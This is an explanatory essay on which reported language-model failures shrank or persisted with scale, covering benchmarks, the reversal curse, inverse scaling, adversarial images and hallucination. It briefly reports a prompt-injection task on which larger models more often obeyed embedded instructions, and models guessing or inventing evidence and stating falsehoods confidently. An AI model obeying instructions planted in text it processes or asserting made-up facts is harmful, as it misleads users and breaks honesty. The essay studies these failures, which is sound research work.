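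Alexander has proposed a way to tell whether such errors are disappearing. Early in 2023 he gave a 30% chance that in 2028 Marcus would still be able to find at least three fairly normal situations in which the most advanced language models, more than half the time, make ridiculous errors that a human teenager wouldn't make. *Gary Marcus*, an entry in an index to Alexander's blog, preserves the wording. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a version open to anyone, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* It resolves "yes" if Marcus, or someone in his role, finds three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer and a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Tricks that resemble hacking, such as exploiting a rare string of characters that a model cannot process properly, don't count. Traders put the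 chance of a "yes" at 43% in 2025.

Unlike the terms of the bet Marcus offered in 2022, these terms exclude a question that a model misses one time in fifty. But traders have disputed whether the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi would count, since a teenager could solve it but might not have the patience to make all the moves. One trader solved it by hand without a mistake and found it tedious.

The terms also don't limit how long Marcus may search. His 2025 offer to Alexander comes closer to setting a limit. In less than an hour, he had found half a dozen failures of compositionality in GPT-4o that a teenager could spot, and he predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. If he and Alexander agreed on a number of hours in advance, the time he took to find failures would measure progress better than whether he eventually found any.

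## Which failures reported between 2012 and 2023 went away

Most of Marcus's examples are single prompts that somebody has to grade by eye. Other researchers built tests with hundreds or thousands of questions and fixed scoring rules, so it is easier to see whether the failures they reported went away.

### Ten failures and their later scores

The table lists failures measured by the end of 2023 and measured again on a later system with the same or a similar test.

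| Failure | Early score | Later score | Years between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | 57% (2018) | 90% (2019) | 1 | Pretraining, then training on similar questions |
| Ignoring distracting text (altered SQuAD) | 39 out of 100 (2017) | 69 out of 100 (2019) | 2 | Pretraining |
| Carrying out longer commands than in training (SCAN) | 21% (2017) | 99.7% (2022) | 4.5 | Pretraining, and prompts that split up the command |
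| Combining a new verb with known words (SCAN) | 1% (2017) | At least 99% (2022) | 4.5 | Pretraining, and prompts that split up the command |
| Marcus and Davis's commonsense prompts | 45% (2020) | 50% (2022) | 2 | Training to follow instructions |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 44% (2020) | 86% (2023) | 3 | Mainly scaling |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 7% (2021) | 70% (2023) | 2 | Better pretrained models and training on worked solutions |
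| Drawing five complicated scenes | 0 of 5 (2022) | 5 of 5 (2025) | 3 | A different kind of model |
| Multiplication | 59% on three-digit numbers (2023) | 98% on numbers of up to 15 digits (2025) | 2.5 | Long written reasoning |
| Reversing a fact learned in training | 33% on real people (2023) | Near 0% on invented facts (2026) | 2.5 | Nothing, with standard training |

Eight of the ten scores rose by at least 30 percentage points. The table doesn't show what share of all reported failures went away, because it includes only failures that somebody measured twice, and two of its rows come from one paper. It also omits complaints that came without a score, such as Marcus's 2018 objection that deep learning needs too much data and is hard to interpret. Adversarial examples and hallucination, which have proved more persistent, are also missing.

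### Pronouns and invented verbs

In the sentence "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too large", "it" means the vase. If we change "large" to "small", "it" means the box. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, and working out what the pronoun refers to seems to require common sense. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them as a challenge for AI in 2011. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system did better than chance on the original 285 examples until 2018, when one scored 57.1%. A year later a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 90.1%.

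*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a history of the challenge that Davis and Marcus wrote with Kocijan and other colleagues, reports that models had passed the test. But passing did not settle whether the models had common sense. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues that a system could exploit weaknesses in the test without having the intelligence it was supposed to detect. Some researchers suggested making systems explain their answers too, but such questions are harder to write and mark.

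The second example concerns the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested whether neural networks could do this. It introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around left twice", each with one correct sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

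When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. They then trained networks only on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best average score was 20.8%. In another experiment, they trained networks on other verbs in every combination, but on "jump" only by itself. The best network then got 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words right. The networks needed many examples to do well on these commands. After training on eight different combinations with "jump", a network got 38.3% of the rest right, and after 32 it got 88.4% right.

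One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni concluded that the models of the day could not extract systematic rules from their training data. A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so the dispute over the test began long before any model passed it.

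*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) reported that a version of GPT-3 passed without further training. Its prompt contained eight examples of how to split a long command into short ones and 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions. The model solved the short commands in order, using each answer in the next step, and got 99.7% of the long commands right. It got 16.7% with ordinary examples and 16.2% with examples that showed the reasoning but not the splitting.

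The same parameters scored 16.7% with the ordinary prompt and 99.7% with a different one, so the prompt made the difference. The model still mattered, because an earlier version got only 60.7% with the same method that produced the 99.7%. Contamination is unlikely to explain the gain, since a model that had memorized the answers should have done well with the ordinary prompt too.

This result is evidence against the claim that SCAN shows a permanent limit of neural networks, but it does not show that the model discovered the rules by itself. Zhou and colleagues chose examples that covered the meaning of all the commands, and had worked out how to split the commands up. The networks of 2017 had to learn all this from complete commands and their answers. GPT-3's training text also contained the word "jump" in many sentences, so the verb was not new to the model. The method was less successful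 at joining the last letters of a list of words, where it raised the score on 12-word lists from 31.8% to 74.0%.

### Multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect on numbers of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on step-by-step solutions did not help with larger numbers either.

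The researchers suspected that the models were matching patterns from their training data. Among correct answers to problems of a size absent from training, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the working. A model that depended on its working would rarely reach the correct answer after making a mistake.

Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that if every step has the same chance of error, however small, the chance of a correct answer approaches zero as the number of steps grows. They thought the difficulty was fundamental and wrote that it "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution".

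But the argument gives no lower bound on the error rate. It also assumes that a model almost never recovers from a mistake, though a model that checks its work can sometimes recover.

Later models did much better by writing out far more reasoning. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on a sample of 500 multiplication problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. It got 97.8% right with the most reasoning allowed, writing about 8,700 tokens per problem, and 14.2% right with minimal reasoning, writing about 21 tokens per problem.

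The researchers told the models not to use a calculator but could not check whether OpenAI's system used one anyway, so they treat GPT-5's score as an upper bound. GPT OSS 120B, whose parameters are public, scored 87.2%, which suggests that hidden calculators do not explain the whole gain. The theory of written steps described earlier also predicts a large gain. The prediction in *Faith and Fate* was therefore too pessimistic, although asking GPT-4 to show its working differs from training a model to reason at length.

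Models still have not mastered arithmetic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stay above 50% on multiplication up to eight digits but that every model it tested fails at 15. GPT-5 may have done so well in Kreitner and colleagues' test because they mixed short numbers with long ones and required only the first 15 significant digits of the answer. Even addition gets less reliable as the numbers get longer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did not get worse with length.

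*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. If there are 100 problems up to a certain size, a model that is 99% accurate will probably get at least one wrong. That model would score very well on a benchmark, but someone who needs every answer to be right could not trust it. Larger Qwen models tended to have longer horizons, which supports the proponents' view that scaling makes such failures rarer.

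### Facts that models cannot reverse

In 2023, GPT-4 could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) describes a test on 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Training to protect people's privacy might have made GPT-4 withhold some answers, but models without such training showed the same pattern.

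This weakness has lasted, at least in small models with standard training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts. They presented many of the facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and held back the reverse direction of others for the test. Models trained to predict the next token scored near 0% on the held-back reversals.

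Other kinds of training worked better. Coda-Forno and colleagues hid words in a sentence and trained the models to fill them in. On facts about invented celebrities, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 then scored 45.0%, and BERT scored 86.4%. When the researchers never hid the name the model later had to recall, the score dropped to 0%. The models apparently succeeded because they had practised recalling that name from the rest of the sentence.

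They also looked inside the networks to see whether a fact and its reverse were stored as one piece of knowledge. In both kinds of model the two were far apart, and a classifier found no consistent step from one to the other. The models had apparently stored them as separate facts. The classifier could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated link might exist.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead and raised the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from near zero to 50%. They note that many researchers had thought the problem was an inherent limit of models that predict the next token, and they prove that even a one-layer transformer can overcome it with the right data. The claim that such models must fail was therefore wrong, but they still fail by default.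 Users may rarely notice, because models are much better at using facts in their prompt than facts they learned in training. For example, a chatbot that looks up Mary Lee Pfeiffer can read the answer on the page it finds.

### What forecasters expected

It is easy to say afterwards that a limit was bound to be overcome, but some people made predictions beforehand. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind in which people predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them.

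| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Scores on MATH and MMLU were both above the range that the forecasters had given a 90% chance. They had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in 2025, and a model almost reached that three years early. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. Progress was slower than expected only on the altered images, which tested robustness.

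The contest had weaknesses. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000 over four years, or roughly $80 per participant, and the website limited how much uncertainty people could express. The forecasters were also unlucky with the date. Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, their forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the date does not explain why they expected only 21% for 2023. Steinhardt also paid a group with a good forecasting record about $2,500 for a forecast without the website's restrictions. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, four years after Minerva's result.

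People can learn from such mistakes. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year and explained his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was somewhat above it. Forecasters on Metaculus did about as well, but those on Hypermind again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

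Steinhardt also checked whether his forecasts had been right for the reasons he gave. He attributed the improvement on MMLU mainly to scaling, as he had predicted. He thought the improvement on MATH came partly from a better pretrained model, and probably also from training GPT-4 on its own step-by-step solutions after discarding those that reached a wrong answer. A system that could also run code reached 84.3% on MATH that August, but the contest's rules did not allow calculators.

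Steinhardt chose his benchmarks before anyone knew the results, so nobody could leave out the ones that stayed difficult. Four benchmarks are too few to give a general rate, but they are better evidence about what people should have expected than a list, made from memory, of limits that were overcome.

### The missing denominator

To say what share of reported failures went away, we need to know how many failures researchers reported. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues came closest to counting them in *LLLMs* (2025). They started with nearly 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 and kept 64,110 whose titles or abstracts contained suitable keywords. They then used a language model to rate how much each abstract discussed the limitations of language models, which left 14,648 papers. Reasoning was the most common subject of these papers.

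Nobody has gone through those papers and tried each failure on a newer model, so the share of failures that went away is unknown. Even the number of failures is unclear, because one paper can report several and many papers can report the same one. Many papers also mention a limitation only in passing. Of 445 abstracts that people rated by hand to check the method, 169 did so, for example to justify a new technique, and only 46 made limitations a major or sole focus. The papers also start in 2022, so the count would miss the original SCAN paper and most other work from the preceding decade.

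Without a full count, people rely on the failures they have heard of. These are unusual because developers know about them too and try to fix them, while a weakness described once in a workshop paper gets no such attention. By 2022 researchers had built many specialised systems just to solve SCAN, and several groups have designed training methods to overcome the reversal curse.

The record also overrepresents failures that are easy to retest. Anyone can run a multiple-choice test on a new model in an afternoon, so we soon learn when a model passes it. It takes far more work to find out whether a model still gives bad advice over a month of conversations, so fewer people will try. If problems with short, clear answers are also easier for developers to train on, the failures we retest most are the most likely to have gone away.

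Researchers may also be more likely to publish when a new model has solved an old problem than when the problem remains, because they may think nobody would want to read that it is still there.

Some invented numbers show how large the combined effect could be. Suppose researchers have reported 1,000 failures, of which 100 are famous:

| | Reported | Went away | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous failures | 100 | 90 | 90% |
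| Other failures | 900 | 510 | 57% |
| All failures | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Someone who knows only the famous failures will honestly estimate that 90% of all failures went away. Reading more widely corrects only part of this error. Suppose that researchers publish new tests of all the famous failures, but of only 20% of the other failures that went away and 10% of the others that persisted. The literature will then cover 192 failures that went away and 49 that persisted, so someone who reads all of it will estimate 80%, although the true rate is 60%.

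This affects how much a new report should change someone's mind. In the earlier example, five models of different sizes all fail. Someone who thinks 90% of failures go away would start with a 10% chance that the limit is lasting, and that result should raise it to 53%. If she starts at 40%, it should raise it to 87%. She would need to know how often failures actually go away to choose between these starting points.

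### How to measure the rate

A random sample would be enough. Researchers could draw it from the abstracts that Kostikova and colleagues released and a similar collection of older papers. For example, they could select 300 reports that each describe a specific failure, from both widely cited and obscure papers. Before running any new tests, two people would write down what each paper claimed and what result would count as success.

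The researchers would then run each original test on a current model, several times per question, and also run a new version with unpublished questions of the same difficulty. If the model passed only the original, contamination would be a likely reason. Where the older model was still available, they could also try the new prompt or harness on it. That would help show whether models had improved or people had learned to use them better, which the SCAN result leaves partly unclear.

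If 60% of the failures in a simple random sample of 300 had gone away, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to rule out a true rate of 90%. Reports that nobody could test again because the questions or the method had been lost would be a harder problem. If 60 of the 300 could not be tested again, and 150 of the other 240 failures had gone away, the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The researchers should publish that range rather than quietly drop the 60.

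Part of this work is already cheap. For *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to collect 18,127 results from 1,737 papers. This took a day and cost under $500, and they estimate that experts would have needed about 350 hours. But the collection covers only four models, and over two thirds of the results are for GPT-4. Almost a third of the results don't include how the experimenters prompted the model. For a task like SCAN, where the prompt can change the score from 16.7% to 99.7%, a result without that information is of little use. Researchers would also still need to run new tests, which would take most of the money and effort.

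### The view from the end of 2023

By December 2023 models had passed the Winograd and SCAN tests, MMLU scores had nearly doubled, and the record score on MATH had risen tenfold in two years. Even without knowing how often reported failures in general went away, a careful observer could reasonably have given models an 80% chance of passing a well-known test with clear right answers within about five years. The observer should also have expected some of the improvement to come from new prompts and training methods, as it recently had on SCAN and MATH.

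Errors in multiplication seemed likely to go away. GPT-4 could already multiply three-digit numbers more than half the time, and Merrill and Sabharwal had published their proof that writing out steps lets a transformer solve more problems. The reversal curse was harder to judge because the paper on it was three months old, and nobody had shown that more scaling would help with the problem it described in how models store facts.

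It was much less clear that the underlying weaknesses had gone. GPT-3 still failed most long SCAN commands unless someone showed it how to split them up. Critics and defenders of the Winograd test agreed that models had beaten it, but not that the models had acquired common sense. Progress on altered images had been slower than forecasters expected. Some weaknesses remained, and most of the others were unresolved because hardly anyone had followed up a passed test with new questions designed to reveal the same weakness.

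## Failures that persisted or grew with size

Most of the failures described so far shrank as models improved. A few got worse with size, at least for a while. Two of deep learning's best-known weaknesses have persisted, one for more than a decade and the other through every generation of chatbots.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022 researchers offered up to $100,000 for a task on which larger language models did reliably worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that they received 99 entries and tested them on models whose training computation differed by a factor of about 100,000, including private models that entrants could not have used to pick questions. Eleven tasks won $5,000 each, but none met the criteria for a larger prize. People found the tasks easy and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

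One winner, NeQA, inserted the word "not" into multiple-choice questions. A model might have to answer "A beagle is not a type of ___?" with either "dog" or "pigeon". The smallest models guessed. Larger ones had learned that a beagle is a dog but missed the "not", so they chose "dog" and scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

Suppose a model connects beagles with dogs with probability $a$, and if it does, takes account of the "not" with probability $n$. If it guesses the rest of the time, its accuracy is

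$$\frac{1-a}{2} + an$$

In an invented example, a small model ($a = 0.1$, $n = 0$) scores 45%, a medium one ($a = 0.9$, $n = 0.1$) scores 14%, and a large one ($a = 1$, $n = 0.95$) scores 95%. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that scaling makes the problem worse.

Google researchers soon gave the tasks to four sizes of PaLM (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*). The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest.

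| Task | What the model had to do | Trend as PaLM grew |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Worse, then better |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Worse, then better |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol, such as π = 462 | Worse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying an instruction inside it | Worse |
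| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument: if P then Q; not Q; so not P | Worse, then better |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Worse |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Worse, then better |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Worse, then better |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would help answer a question | Worse |
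| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not by how it turned out | Worse, then better |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem when the last example's answer is misleading | Better |

On several of the six tasks where PaLM's scores fell and then rose with size, the largest model did no better than the smallest, and on NeQA it was still close to guessing. Adding a single worked example to the prompt flattened the trend or turned it upwards on the four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse. When PaLM also wrote out its reasoning, it got almost every Modus Tollens question right at every size. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens as well, but it did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

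*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were mostly near perfect. The experiment varied reasoning length, not model size, so it did not retest the original trend, but it does show that these models rarely fail Modus Tollens. Memo Trap was again an exception, because Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it when it reasoned than when it answered immediately.

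### When longer reasoning hurts

Gema and colleagues then looked for new tasks on which extra inference computation would make answers worse. In one, the model has to work out how many games you have. It is told that you have a board game and a video game, that there is a 13% chance they are imported, that you probably have no more than 38 games, and that the number is probably even. Claude Opus 4 answered two when it did not reason first, but after long reasoning it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

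Across 2,500 questions of this kind, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% on the questions with the most distractions, but longer reasoning may not have caused that drop. The researchers had sampled five answers to each question and compared the long ones with the short ones, and a model may write more because it is already confused. When they instead told R1 how much to reason, the steep drop disappeared. Opus 4 got worse under both methods, so the extra reasoning probably did cause it to make errors.

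The effect was also narrow. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on four ordinary sets of arithmetic problems, even though one contained irrelevant details. When models predicted students' grades, reasoning led them to give too much weight to sleep and stress, but a few examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Training can also help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for answering questions about sound that got worse as it reasoned for longer, until the researchers changed which reasoning they rewarded.

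Verbosity may also explain some cases where big models do worse than small ones. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks to 31 models. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with over 70 billion by an average of 28 percentage points.

Hakim then asked seven models for short answers to those 115 problems. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67%, while the small models' fell from 84% to 81%. Asking for short answers thus closed about two thirds of the gap. The gap reversed on only two of the five benchmarks, which supplied 13 and 11 of the problems, and it grew slightly on another.

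The 7.7% is hard to interpret, because Hakim chose the problems after seeing that small models did better on them. With only 31 models, luck alone would put the small ones ahead on some problems. Two of the four "large" models in the second experiment had fewer than 70 billion parameters. And because Hakim asked for brevity only on the 115 problems, we don't know whether it would lower scores on the rest. Still, the same large models gave many more right answers when asked to be brief, so they often had the ability to solve these problems but failed to use it.

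### Images that fool classifiers

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and allows each colour value to change by at most about 3% of its range. A network's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly after standard attack programs have looked for the most damaging change.

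An ordinary network can score about 95% on the original pictures and 0% on this test. Networks trained to resist the changes do much better, but progress has been slow. The record was 66.6% at the June 2022 deadline of Steinhardt's contest. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised it to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The best entry on the main public leaderboard was at 75.3% when Bunzel reviewed it in *VanillaBench* (2026). That network got 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

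To test whether scale would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted a scaling law to the results. The law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation a developer uses. Matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is nearly a billion times the computation used by their best network, which took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

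In a small study, the researchers estimated that people get only about 90% of the altered pictures right, because some changes really do make a horse look like something else. The best networks are therefore about 15 points behind people, rather than 25. The estimate of $10^{30}$ is also based on today's training methods, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs better ones.

Results on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, support that conclusion. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two networks with the same design and 88 million parameters each, which scored 39% and 53% under attack. A network with 23 million parameters did as well as one with 104 million.

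Size helps more against cruder alterations to images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 image models on random noise, hidden patches, changes of artistic style and similar alterations. A tenfold increase in model size made these alterations 13.4% less successful on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why adversarial examples have persisted. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 dimensions, but the pictures that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060, and most of them look like noise to a person. A region that large comes close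 to every point in the space, so a small change to a photograph of a dog is always enough to make the network call it a cat.

Among 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, as the explanation predicts. This correlation does not establish the cause, though, and the researchers derived the link between dimension and distance only for a simplified shape. They found the same problem in CLIP, a model trained on a massive collection of captioned images. Its region for "a photo of a bedroom" was about as large as its region for a string of random letters.

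This is the clearest case of a failure that more scaling has not removed. But Gwern notes that researchers had largely abandoned the problem, which may also explain the slow progress, and nobody has spent anything close to a chatbot's training budget on it.

### Why models make things up

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

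Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace the problem first to pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If the training text gives many birthdays only once, there must be many others that it never gives at all, and a model that imitates the text will produce dates for those people too. With at least 99% probability, the error rate on such facts satisfies

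$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, $w$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. With a billion examples and $s$ at 20%, a model with $\delta = 0$ will get at least about 19% of its answers wrong.

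The bound applies to any training method, so it still holds for a larger model trained on the same data. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, but the errors in real data should only make hallucination worse. The assumption about $\delta$ matters more, because it may not hold after pretraining. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since a model with badly matched probabilities could lower its loss by adjusting them, but later training need not keep it there. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

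Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still guess when they are unsure because of the way people grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who train for high scores will train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

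Such a rule would work only if models can identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites some evidence that they can, from work showing that larger models estimate their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

Some false answers have a different cause and have been easier to fix. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

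Reasoning helps much less with facts that a model never learned. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 models factual questions without letting them search for answers, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and by over 15 for GPT-5 mini as they reasoned for longer. The share fell for two of the 14 models, mainly because they more often declined to answer.

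The increases had a similar explanation. When gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, reasoned for longer, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, it invented evidence as its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and its answer was wrong.

These figures compare each model with itself, so they don't show whether newer models hallucinate less than older ones. A fair comparison would need the same questions and the same policy on declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues told models to answer only if sure, but they dropped that instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because those two declined more than 80% of the questions. A company could sharply cut its model's hallucination rate by making it decline more often, even if the model knew no more than before.

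### What the impossibility proofs cover

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further than Kalai and colleagues, arguing in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no amount of scaling can remove five weaknesses: hallucination, poor use of long inputs, faulty reasoning, unreliable use of retrieved documents, and poor coordination between text and images.

Their accounts of the last three describe how current systems work. They say faulty reasoning comes from training that rewards likely text instead of valid inference. This fairly describes pretraining, but reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. The proven limits on answering in a single pass also do not cover models that write out their steps. They attribute the trouble with images to training dominated by text, which developers could change. They argue that retrieving more documents also brings in more irrelevant text,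 while the model can process only a limited amount. A better search engine would help.

The case that models handle long inputs poorly rests partly on proofs that hold under certain conditions. One proof shows that a model will barely learn to connect distant words if its training rarely requires it to, a problem developers can address by training on more long documents. Another shows that the original transformer's method of marking word order gives almost no information about words that are far apart, though their content can still connect them. In practice, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was trained on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens but used only about 64,000 effectively.

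A third difficulty is that relevant words must compete with irrelevant ones for the model's attention. Suppose one relevant token scores $m$ points higher than each of $N$ others. Its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + N}$$

To get half of the attention, it needs a lead of $m = \ln N$. Lengthening the input a thousandfold, from a thousand tokens to a million, makes the task harder but only doubles the required lead, from 6.9 to 13.8.

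Only the argument about hallucination is meant to cover every possible model. All the models can be listed as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. If the "correct" answer to each question $s_i$ is defined as something other than model $h_i$'s answer, every model gets at least one question wrong. Mohsin and colleagues extend this to infinitely many errors per model. Their printed proof mistakenly goes through each model only once, but a sequence that keeps returning to every model would fix it.

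The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers in terms of the models' outputs. It does not show that any model must be wrong about a question somebody would want to ask.

Another of their theorems concerns a real problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. A model that must answer "stops" or "runs for ever" will therefore be wrong infinitely often. But a model that may abstain can run the program for a million steps, answer "stops" if it does, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It will never be wrong, though it will often be unhelpful. The theorem would also apply to any person who could reason only as a computer does and had to answer every time.

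Mohsin and colleagues also claim to prove that learning many unrelated facts takes an impractical number of examples. Their proof relies on a result about how many examples are enough, which cannot show how many are necessary. Their number is also too high when the examples contain no errors, since a learner could store each fact after seeing it once. Their weaker point, that a model cannot know an arbitrary fact it has never seen, still holds.

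Tools get around some of these results but not others. Turing's theorem still applies to a model that has a calculator or a program to run, because the combination is still a program. But the argument about unseen facts no longer applies when a search engine can supply a birthday that was missing from the training data. Mohsin and colleagues accept that retrieval can reduce hallucination but say it cannot eliminate it. That is right for a system that must answer everything. For a system that may decline, the important measure is how many useful answers it must give up to avoid false ones, and none of the theorems sets a useful limit on that number.

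## The ARC puzzles and how they fell

For about five years, language models' failure on a set of coloured puzzles seemed to be one that more scaling would not fix. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. People could solve most of them without practice, while language models that wrote fluent essays solved almost none. AI systems have since scored highly on three versions of the test, so we can check what each side said along the way.

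### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn many other things. But a chess program may owe its skill to its programmers' knowledge or to an enormous number of practice games. Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" any level of skill this way without making the system better at handling anything new.

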